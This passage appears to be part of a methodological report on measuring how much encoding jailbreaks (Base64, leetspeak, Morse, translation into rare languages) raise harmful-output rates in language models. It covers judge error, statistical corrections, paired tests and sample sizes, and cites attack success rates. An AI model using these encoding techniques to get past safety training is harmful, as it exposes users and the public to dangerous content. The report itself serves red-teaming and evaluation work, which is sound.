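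A model's ability to read the encoding explains much of the difference. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, decoding successfully correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.79), and Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher reduced the stronger models' accuracy only slightly, so the averages understate the loss from the harder ciphers. Accuracy also fell more on questions that required reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 12.0% on a biology set that mainly tests recall. Decoding alone may not be enough. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models could translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

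Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from capability. For most attacks, the tax was about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion. Differences in the models and attacks tested partly explain the conflicting results. The Llama models were different sizes from one 2024 generation, and the attacks with the highest tax relied on rewriting. All 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study use fixed templates or encodings, where the model's ability to read the text matters more. That study is the better guide for encodings, though it covers only one company's models.

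The two taxes also fit into the three-factor formula differently. Nikolić and colleagues left out questions that the model didn't answer, so their tax mostly affects u. Zhu and colleagues counted every question, so the losses they measured combine failures to decode with poor answers. A team that also multiplied by a separate decoding rate would count the decoding failures twice. Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, because a model that can't read a word will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

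If these losses carried over to harmful requests, an average jailbreak would have to raise Haiku 4.5's compliance by about half to match the plain prompt (1 / 0.669 ≈ 1.5). For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, an 8% rise would be enough. So an encoding that looked harmless on an older model is worth retesting on that model's successor. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend that developers' safety arguments not rely on jailbroken models giving worse answers.

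They did not measure how often the models refuse, and Maskey and colleagues tested models from 2024, so neither study provides the compliance factor c for a current frontier model. A developer who wants to know whether such a model refuses harmful requests in Base64 has to measure it.

### Does uplift show that safety training failed to generalize?

*Jailbroken* proposed an explanation for encoding attacks that people still often repeat. A model learns to read Base64 from the enormous range of text in its initial training. Its later safety training is much narrower and teaches it to refuse harmful requests mainly in ordinary language. When a harmful request arrives in Base64, the model can follow it but has never learned to refuse it. *Jailbroken* calls this mismatched generalization. As an argument from a measured uplift, it runs like this:

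1. The target understands requests in the encoding.
2. It refuses the same requests in plain English.
3. It complies with more of them when they are encoded, and nothing else has changed.
4. Its safety training included few or no requests in that encoding.
5. So its refusals failed to carry over from plain text to encoded text that it understands.

The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is good evidence for this account. Both refused nearly all the plain prompts, but Base64 worked only on GPT-4, the one that could read it. If strange text simply confused models into misbehaving, GPT-3.5 Turbo would be expected to misbehave more.

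The third premise is on weaker ground, because the successful attack encoded the reply as well as the request. *Jailbroken* also tested the two changes separately:

| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request, plain reply | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 reply only | 6% | 3% |
| Both | 34% | 38% |

Encoding only the request made the attack succeed on two more of the 32 prompts on GPT-4 and on no more on Claude. Most of the effect appeared only when both the request and the reply were in Base64. *Jailbroken* suggests that the opening words of a reply help steer a model towards a refusal, and that writing in Base64 disrupts this. A defender of the argument can answer that safety training rarely covers Base64 replies either, so a gap in training still explains the failure. That may well be right, but it is a claim about whole conversations in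 Base64, not about the target's ability to recognize a harmful request.

A target may also understand only part of an encoded request. Maskey and colleagues noticed models writing "boom" where the hidden text had "bomb". A target that misreads the one harmful word may comply because the request looks innocent, even though it would have refused had it read the word correctly. A team can check for this by limiting the comparison to seed prompts that the target transcribes without error in a separate run. If the uplift persists on those prompts, misreading can't easily explain it. The result would apply only to prompts that the target is willing to transcribe, which may be milder than the rest.

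Outsiders can rarely check the fourth premise, since developers seldom publish their safety-training data. *Jailbroken* acknowledges that its evidence about proprietary models is indirect. The premise was plausible in 2023, but Base64 and leetspeak have since become standard options in red-teaming tools, and any developer could have added them to its training. If a target has seen thousands of refusals in Base64 and still complies with encoded harmful requests, lack of coverage doesn't explain the failure. In a system with a filter, the filter may be what stops the plain requests, so the uplift may have nothing to do with the model's training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats mismatched generalization as a hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood.

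A zero or negative uplift doesn't refute the argument. Target C shows no uplift because it doesn't meet the first premise. Refusing encoded requests also doesn't show that a target's safety training has generalized well, since Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless encoded requests too. Its refusals carried over to the encoding, but it couldn't tell which encoded requests it should refuse.

Researchers could test this explanation on an open model. They would train one copy on Base64 examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and a second copy on the same examples in plain English. If the uplift for Base64 disappears in the first copy and remains in the second, missing training coverage is the likely cause. The first copy must also keep answering new harmless requests in Base64, or it has only learned to refuse the format. Testing both copies in ROT13 would show whether a developer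 has to train against each encoding separately.

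## How the judge's errors distort the uplift

A judge can miss a harmful response or label a harmless one harmful, where the team's own standard of success determines which responses are harmful. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it labels harmful, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it labels harmful.

Suppose 10 of the 200 responses in one condition are truly harmful, a true rate of 5%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. On average it catches 9 of the 10 harmful responses and wrongly flags 3.8 of the 190 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 12.8 out of 200, or 6.4%. With θ for the true rate, the same calculation gives a general formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues use to analyze judge error:

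measured rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

At a true rate of 5%, there are 19 harmless responses for every harmful one. Raising the FPR by one percentage point therefore changes the measured rate as much as raising the TPR by 19 points.

### Equal errors shrink the uplift

The formula can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the FPR at the front cancels when the team subtracts one measured rate from the other:

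measured uplift = (TPR − FPR) × true uplift

Suppose the 5% and 12% in the invented suite are the true rates. This judge would measure 6.4% and 12.56%, an uplift of 6.16 points instead of 7. The measured uplift has the right sign as long as the judge does better than chance. The judge's errors distort the ratio of the two rates more than the difference. The ratio falls from 2.4 to 2.0 with this judge, and with an FPR of 0.10 it would fall to 1.4, while the difference would still be 5.6 points.

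The measured uplift shrinks because an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows. The judge in this example overstates true rates below about 17% and understates those above it.

In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges scored the same stored responses to a code-based attack. Their success rates differed by a factor of two to four, and they disagreed about whether runnable code without the harmful part counts as a success. Even so, adding a decoy image significantly lowered the rate under all four judges. Each judge's errors may have been about equal with and without the decoy, because both conditions used the same attack and probably produced similar-looking code.

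### Unequal errors can create an uplift

Encoded requests often produce responses that look nothing like the plain ones, and the judge's error rates may change with them. In this example, Base64 has no effect on the target at all:

| | Plain | Base64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly harmful responses out of 200 | 10 | 10 |
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| FPR | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Harmful responses caught | 9 | 8 |
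| Harmless responses flagged | 3.8 | 28.5 |
| Measured rate | 6.4% | 18.25% |

The judge's errors alone produce an uplift of 11.85 points. When the true rate is the same in both conditions, the false uplift is

θ × (change in TPR) + (1 − θ) × (change in FPR)

Here the lower TPR reduces the measured uplift by 0.5 percentage points, and the higher FPR increases it by 12.35. Running more seed prompts would not correct this error, because the measured rates would only converge on 6.4% and 18.25%.

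Unequal errors can also hide a real uplift. Suppose Base64 truly raises the rate from 5% to 12%, but the target answers in Base64 and the judge can rarely read it. If the TPR falls to 0.4 and the FPR stays at 0.02, the measured rate for Base64 is 6.56%, which is 0.16 points above the measured plain rate. A team is less likely to notice this mistake. Zhang and colleagues found twelve measurement defects in their own work on encoded prompts, and six of them made the models look safer. They point out that a broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, which gives nobody a reason to look for a bug.

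Readers can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy how much its errors distort the uplift. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that each respond harmfully half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each target's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed harmful responses for the first target and mostly harmless responses flagged as harmful for the second.

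Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if every response were harmless. Giving both conditions the same number of attempts doesn't remove the distortion if the FPRs differ. With the FPRs in the table and twelve independent attempts, the judge would count about 22% of the plain seed prompts and 86% of the encoded ones as successes if every response were harmless.

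### Why the errors differ between conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models to plain prompts and four attacks. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where random guessing would be right half the time, one widely used classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain prompts and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the type of harm.

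These figures exaggerate how inaccurate the judges are on a whole test run, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. For the same reason, we can't calculate a TPR or an overall FPR from the study. But it is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on one attack and target doesn't carry over to another.

Judges also make errors on Base64 responses. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting privacy leaks, shows how several judges handled a Base64 reply to a request for a taxpayer's identification number. One judge flagged the reply because answering in Base64 suggested compliance, and another treated the encoding itself as a violation. A third wrongly claimed that the string contained a real number. A fourth failed to decode the string and called it safe because the number was "only"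 in encoded form, but by that reasoning it would have called a real leak safe too. This single example gives no error rates, but it shows that judges can err in either direction when they can't read a response.

Rules that look for refusal phrases can fail more simply, by counting encoded refusals or gibberish as jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied such a rule, alongside a model judge, to about 215,000 responses. The rule counts a response as a jailbreak if it has at least 10 characters, does not begin with an error or block message, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. It is free and instant, and it catches standard refusals well, but neither a refusal written in Base64 nor gibberish contains any of the phrases. A keyword rule could have counted all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's unclear Base64 responses in *Jailbroken*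 as successes, which would have produced an uplift of 91 points for an attack that had none.

Model judges can make the same mistake even though they don't use a list of phrases. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge on responses to harmless plain requests, where any "jailbreak" label is an error. It labeled 61% to 70% of them successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate it reported was within one point of 100% minus the refusal rate, so it was detecting little besides whether the model had refused.

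The version of the request shown to the judge can also cause errors. If the team shows the judge the encoded request with the wrapper, the judge may be unable to read it, or may mistake decoding for the task. In the second case, a response that only writes out the hidden text looks like compliance.

### The same attack under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how far apart judges can be on translated text. They translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages that are rare in training data, and sent them to three open models. They translated the responses back into English and scored them with a keyword rule, a trained classifier, and a model judge that used Souly and colleagues' rubric. They scored the plain requests too, so it is possible to calculate an uplift for each judge from the 150 combinations of request and model:

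| | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Uplift | +83.3 points | +61.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Uplift | +53.3 points | −1.3 points | +29.3 points |

Translation was the most effective of eight attacks according to the keyword rule and the classifier, and the least effective according to the model judge. The judges' results also differ on whether it raised the harmful-output rate. The negative uplift in the last column is more striking because the translated requests had four chances to succeed and the plain ones had one.

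Which judge was more lenient depended on the attack. The classifier counted many more successes than the model judge on translated requests, but when an attack set the request in a fictional story, the classifier counted none and the model judge counted 56 out of 150.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the judges may apply different definitions of success. Reading the responses helps, and some errors are obvious even to a non-expert. In 31 of its 50 final responses, Vicuna, one of the three models, only translated the request back into English, apparently because it took translation as the task. The keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successes. The classifier counted 40, so at least 21 of its successes were only translations.

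That makes the model judge's 2.7% more believable, but Nguyen and colleagues had not validated that judge against human labels. It may have missed harmful responses that were translated from Zulu into awkward English. The true rate is probably much closer to 2.7% than to 96%, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

### Preparing the responses for the judge

The team can prevent many of these errors by making the plain and encoded responses as similar as possible before anyone judges them.

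The team should decode the responses first. An ordinary program can do this for Base64 or ROT13 without changing the content. Looser encodings may need a model, which has to preserve mistakes, because a decoder that corrects gibberish can make a failed attack look successful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one model writes decoding instructions, and the decoding prompt forbids adding, removing or correcting anything. The team should also keep the original responses to check the decoding.

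Next, as with reworded requests, the judge should compare each response with the seed prompt, without seeing the encoded request or the wrapper. The human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise saw the original prompt. To check for repetition, Zhang and colleagues also recalculate a result without the responses that echo the request, and don't report the result if it changes by more than its margin of error.

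The judge should also not know which condition a response came from. Medical researchers call this blinding, and they use it because a doctor who knows which patients got the drug may see improvement where there is none. A red team can remove the condition names, shuffle the plain and encoded responses together, and give them to the judge one at a time. People who label the responses shouldn't see the automated judge's verdicts either. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording whether reviewers knew the attack or the model.

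Blinding is seldom perfect, because decoded responses may contain odd spellings or broken sentences that reveal their condition. The team can check this by asking the labelers to guess the condition of each response. If they guess much better than chance, their expectations may still be affecting the labels. Even with perfect blinding, the judge's error rates may differ between conditions if it assesses broken text less accurately.

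### Measuring the judge's errors by hand

People have to label a sample of responses from each condition and compare their labels with the judge's to find out how large the remaining errors are. MLCommons publishes error rates for its judge, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely assess a judge separately for each target. They recommend assessing it separately for each target and each attack.

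The sample must include responses that the judge labeled harmless, because otherwise the team can't learn how many harmful responses the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its success rates by multiplying them by precision, the share of "harmful" labels that are right. In one case this moved Best-of-N jailbreaking from the highest success rate to the lowest. The method removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. Precision measured in one condition also can't be used in another. In the worked example, it is 70% for the plain responses and 22% for the Base64 ones.

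Lee and colleagues work out how to divide hand labels between harmless and harmful responses. When harmful responses are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so most of the labels should go to harmless responses. Their rule gives a ratio of about seven harmless responses to one harmful response in the plain condition and about four to one in the Base64 condition. Nobody knows in advance which responses are harmful, so they start with a pilot sample of about ten of each.

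The team can also check for false positives without hand labels by sending harmless requests both plain and encoded, as it would to test for refusals based on format, and counting how often the judge reports a jailbreak. Each report is a false positive. A large gap between the plain and encoded rates is a warning that the judge's FPR may differ between the two conditions. These rates can't replace the FPR in the formula, though, because a helpful answer to a harmless request differs from a failed answer to a harmful one.

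For a suite of 200 seed prompts and one encoding, people could label all 400 responses, which may be better than using a smaller set of hand labels to correct a model judge. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of hand labels to correct a judge with using them to estimate the rate directly. Their formula implies that, if the true rate is 5% and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, the judge must be right about 96% of the time before the correction gives the more precise estimate. On a benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough for the correction to be more precise.

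### Correcting the rates

With estimates of the TPR and FPR, the team can solve the error formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. It requires a TPR above the FPR. In the worked example, each condition has its own error rates:

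plain: (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 5%

Base64: (0.1825 − 0.15) / (0.8 − 0.15) = 5%

The false uplift disappears. If the team had hand-labeled only the plain responses and applied the judge's error rates on those to both conditions, it would have estimated a Base64 rate of 18.5% and a corrected uplift of 13.5 points, which is worse than the uncorrected 11.85.

Researchers sometimes apply a judge's measured error rates to new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. On 164 hand-labeled pairs, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the study used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, and the hand-labeled set included no pairs of that kind. The study describes applying the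 same error rates to these pairs as plausible but untested. The assumption is less plausible for encoded responses.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of harmful responses differs between the hand-labeled sample and the full test, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. They justify that condition by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both. But using the same judge doesn't ensure equal error rates when one set of responses is fluent English and the other is decoded Morse.

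### When the correction fails

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them much worse. Fiedler tested two models on biology questions with known answers, and the first was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge's raw labels put the first model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a margin of error that ruled out a tie. The judge was barely better than chance on the first model's answers, where its TPR was only 0.09 above its FPR, compared with 0.38 above on the second model's.

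Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to be useful. It was close to zero, with a range from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The correction divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so when the two rates are close, small errors in estimating them become large errors in the result.

This can matter even with a fairly good judge. Suppose the team estimates the Base64 FPR from 100 harmless responses. It should expect 15 false positives, but could easily get 12. The corrected Base64 rate would then be 9.2%, and the estimated uplift would be 4.2 points when the true uplift is zero. If the team also estimates the TPR from 10 harmful responses in the same pilot run, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about ±13 points. Hand-labeling all 200 Base64 responses would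 reduce that margin to about ±3 points.

A corrected rate can be negative. If the measured plain rate is 1% and the estimated FPR is 2%, the formula gives −1.1%. This may happen by chance or because the hand-labeled responses differ from the ones in the test.

Fiedler recommends reporting the TPR, the FPR and the difference between them for each group of responses, and checking whether that difference is similar across groups. Passing this check is not enough to justify using the same error rates for every group. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the check showed no clear problem, yet correcting with shared rates still made one model look significantly worse. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in one condition, and 0.95 and 0.15 in the other, would also pass because the difference is 0.80 in both, but it would create a false uplift of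 5 points.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the hand-labeled rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = hand-labeled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the hand-labeled ones)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate depends only on the hand labels. On the biology questions, this method got the direction right but overstated the lead, putting it at about 14 points. To estimate an uplift this way, the team would need to hand-label a random sample of responses from each condition. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased if the share of harmful responses in the hand-labeled sample differs from the share in the full test, as it would if someone had deliberately searched for harmful ones.

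Adding more judges is not a dependable substitute for hand labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, and averaging their scores did not reliably bring the result closer to the human ratings.

For best-of-K rates, the team has to validate the whole procedure, including how it picks among the K responses, because error rates for single responses don't describe the errors in the final count. Even a good correction fixes only the average rates. It can't identify which of the 36 or so flagged Base64 responses are false positives, so the counts of gained and lost seed prompts stay wrong until someone reads the responses.

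## How certain a single uplift is

Even if the judge labels every response correctly, the 7-point uplift for Base64 in the invented suite may be partly due to chance. A different set of 200 seed prompts would almost certainly give a different figure, and resending the same 200 might too.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

A standard error (SE) is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when only chance separates them. For a rate p measured on n independent seed prompts, with one response each:

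SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the Base64 rate of 12%, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of that rate, from 7.5% to 16.5%. If the team repeated the test many times with new seed prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out these textbook formulas for language-model tests. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of similar questions, so the interval describes the larger set. A team that cares only about its own 200 seed prompts faces less uncertainty, since only the target's answers can vary. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed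 set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the larger set "generalized accuracy". The larger set usually matters more because attackers won't stick to the team's prompts. But red teams rarely draw their seed prompts at random, and no formula can make an interval calculated from prompts about fraud apply to prompts about weapons.

### McNemar's test

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the encoding had no effect on the rate. In the example, 178 of the 200 seed prompts got the same label with and without the encoding, so only the other 22, the discordant pairs, indicate which condition has the higher rate. In 18 of those pairs, only the Base64 version produced a harmful output, and in the other 4, only the unmodified version did.

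If Base64 made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, calculates how often 22 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 4:

p = 2 × [choose(22, 0) + choose(22, 1) + … + choose(22, 4)] / 2²² = 2 × 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.004

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 230 tests (p ≈ 0.004). In Python, SciPy calculates this with `binomtest(18, 22, 0.5)`. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used the same function to compare two language models on Yiddish. The result is strong evidence that the rate changed, but the p-value is not the probability that Base64 has no effect, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

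The exact version of this test is stricter than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios where the two true rates were equal. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the exact test gave a false alarm only 2% of the time on average, so it also misses real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and never exceeded a 5% false-alarm rate in their scenarios.

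With 18 gains and 4 losses, the mid-p value is 0.0026, so the choice between the exact and mid-p tests hardly matters. With 9 gains and 2 losses, the exact test would give 0.065 and the mid-p test 0.039, so a team that chose its test after seeing both could report whichever result it preferred.

### The paired interval

The interval for the uplift also depends on the discordant pairs:

SE of the uplift = √( [(gained + lost) / n − uplift²] / n ) = √( (0.11 − 0.0049) / 200 ) ≈ 2.3 points

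The 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 11.5 points. A team that had only the two rates would have to combine their standard errors, √(1.5² + 2.3²) ≈ 2.8 points, and would get a wider interval of 1.6 to 12.4. Pairing narrows the interval because some seed prompts are easy in both forms, and subtracting one form's result from the other's for each prompt cancels out that shared easiness.

Leetspeak and Morse had the same 7-point uplift as Base64, but their gains and losses differed:

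| Encoding | Gained | Lost | Paired 95% interval | Exact p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leetspeak | 14 | 0 | 3.5 to 10.5 points | 0.0001 |
| Base64 | 18 | 4 | 2.5 to 11.5 points | 0.004 |
| Morse | 24 | 10 | 1.4 to 12.6 points | 0.02 |

Without the pairing, all three would have the same interval, 1.6 to 12.4. The paired interval for Morse is slightly wider because no seed prompt succeeded in both plain English and Morse. The team should still report the paired interval, since it reflects what happened.

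These intervals assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the counts are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the assumption on simulated results. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code, and for paired results, a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two conditions.

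Tango's score interval is another option for paired counts. It tries every possible uplift θ and keeps those that the data don't contradict. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the formula, which in this report's terms is

z(θ) = (gained − lost − n × θ) / √( n × (2q + θ × (1 − θ)) )

where q is the best estimate of the share of losses if θ were the true uplift. The interval contains every θ for which z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For Base64 it runs from 2.6 to 12.1 points. At θ = 0 the formula reduces to 14/√22, the large-sample version of McNemar's test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test gives a p-value below 0.05.

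### Ten responses are not ten seed prompts

Suppose the team sends every seed prompt ten times in each form, for 4,000 responses. If the target gave the same response every time it received the same prompt, the team would count 180 gains and 40 losses. Treating these as 2,000 independent pairs would narrow the interval to between 5.6 and 8.4 points, even though the 3,600 extra responses added no information.

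Miller's remedy is to average the responses within each seed prompt before calculating the error. For each seed prompt, the team subtracts the share of plain responses that were harmful from the share of Base64 responses that were harmful. The average of these 200 differences is the uplift, and

SE = (standard deviation of the differences) / √200

If the target always gave the same response to the same prompt, this calculation would give the original interval of 2.5 to 11.5 points. McNemar's test requires a single label per condition, so it doesn't apply to the averages, but the team can instead check whether the interval excludes zero.

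When the target's answers vary, repeats do make the uplift more precise. The variance of the uplift, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

variance = (variation between seed prompts + variation between answers / K) / n

Here K is the number of responses per seed prompt in each condition. If two-thirds of the variation in the example came from the responses, raising K to ten would reduce the margin from ±4.5 to ±2.8 points. Raising it to a thousand would only reduce the margin to ±2.6, because repeats can't remove the differences between seed prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that responses typically contribute more than questions to the noise in paired comparisons. It compared models on general benchmarks, and the balance may be different for refusals.

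Lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent is a poor way to reduce uncertainty. Miller shows that it can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. Averaging several answers per question removes the first kind of variation but not the second.

Seed prompts may also resemble each other. If someone wrote the 200 prompts by filling in 20 templates with ten topics each, a target that fails on one may well fail on its siblings. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

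design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups, which for an uplift means the correlation between the differences. With groups of ten and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the interval for Base64 widens to between 0.8 and 13.2 points. It can be much larger. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found two models whose difference came mostly from a few subjects. The simple formula called for 432 questions to tell them apart, and the corrected one called for 13,621.

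Teams that prefer simulation to formulas can draw whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculate the uplift each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions and their paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) also handles paired and repeated results.

A write-up should state whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the card reported that 4 prompts produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts, but they can't work out the share of responses, which is closer to what users would see.

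The intervals in this section also leave out uncertainty about the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the judge model and its instructions and found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Intervals that included this uncertainty would have been two to three times as wide. The problem may be milder for an uplift, since some of the judge's errors cancel between the baseline and attack rates.

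### How many seed prompts are enough

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. To plan a test, the team guesses the uplift δ and the share of discordant pairs D. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the number of seed prompts needed is about

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − δ²))² / δ²

With δ at 7 points and D at 11%, as in the Base64 results, the formula gives 174 seed prompts. Kotawala's slightly simpler formula gives 169. The invented suite of 200 is therefore just large enough for an effect of this size. It would be too small for Morse, which has the same uplift but 17% discordant pairs and so requires 270 seed prompts. Leetspeak requires only 110, so the suite would be more than large enough.

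Smaller effects take far more prompts to detect. Detecting an uplift of 3.5 points instead of 7, with the same share of discordant pairs, takes about 700 seed prompts. Changes in low rates are hard to detect for the same reason. Kaur calculates that two unpaired sets of 520 prompts have only a 23% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and that 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts in each set.

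Extra responses can partly replace extra seed prompts. If two-thirds of the variation comes from the responses, Miller's sample-size formula implies that collecting ten responses per prompt in each condition, instead of one, would reduce the number of seed prompts needed from 169 to 68. That would take 1,360 queries instead of 338, so it makes sense only when good seed prompts are harder to get than responses.

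Some standard sample-size calculators make it easy to plan a test that is half the necessary size. They are designed for two separate groups, and Kotawala shows that a common adjustment for pairing, multiplying their output by one minus the correlation, can give the wrong size. In an example that needed 1,028 questions, the popular program G*Power led to an answer of 515.

### A small scan

Microsoft's developer blog has a tutorial that shows how little a small scan can separate. Fox (2025), in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, tested a shopping assistant for an outdoor-goods store. With a small open model, Hermes 3 3B, behind the assistant, the results by type of attack were:

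| Type of attack | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (text transformations such as Morse) | 2 of 24 | 8.3% |
| Moderate (rewording the request in a hypothetical past) | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Difficult (the same rewording, then URL encoding) | 3 of 16 | 18.8% |

The rates rise with difficulty, from 8.3% for easy attacks to 18.8% for difficult ones, but the tutorial gives no error bars. The Wilson interval runs from 2% to 26% for the easy attacks and from 7% to 43% for the difficult ones. Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups, gives a p-value of 0.37. If the two types were equally effective, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such scans. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 165 attacks of each type.

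Fox also found 5 successes in 16 attacks about self-harm and none in 16 about hate, and suggests the model had less training on self-harm. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.04 for this gap, but this is weak evidence because the gap is the largest of several a reader could have picked out. The tutorial doesn't list results for the plain questions separately, so nobody can calculate an uplift from it.

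### Zero harmful responses

With GPT-4o mini behind the same assistant, Fox reported a success rate of 0%. The ordinary formula gives a rate of zero a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still produce no harmful responses at least 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the GPT-4o mini scan used the same 56 attacks as the Hermes scan, the upper limit on GPT-4o mini's harmful-response rate is about 5%. For 0 harmful responses in 200, the limit is about 1.5%.

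When the measured baseline is zero, the true ratio is very uncertain. If 24 of 200 Base64 requests succeed and none of the plain ones do, the true baseline could be 1.5% or 0.001%. A true Base64 rate of 12% would be 8 times the first baseline and 12,000 times the second. The difference in percentage points is less uncertain, and Tango's confidence interval for the 12-point uplift runs from about 8 to 17 points.

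Kaur, writing in July 2026, worked out what else a clean result can establish. The method compares two hypotheses, such as a harm rate of 1% and a rate half as high. A run of n prompts with no harmful responses multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))ⁿ

For 200 prompts, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is 0.37, so the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of 2.7. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.1, and the clean run is almost worthless. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer:

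| What a clean result should achieve | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
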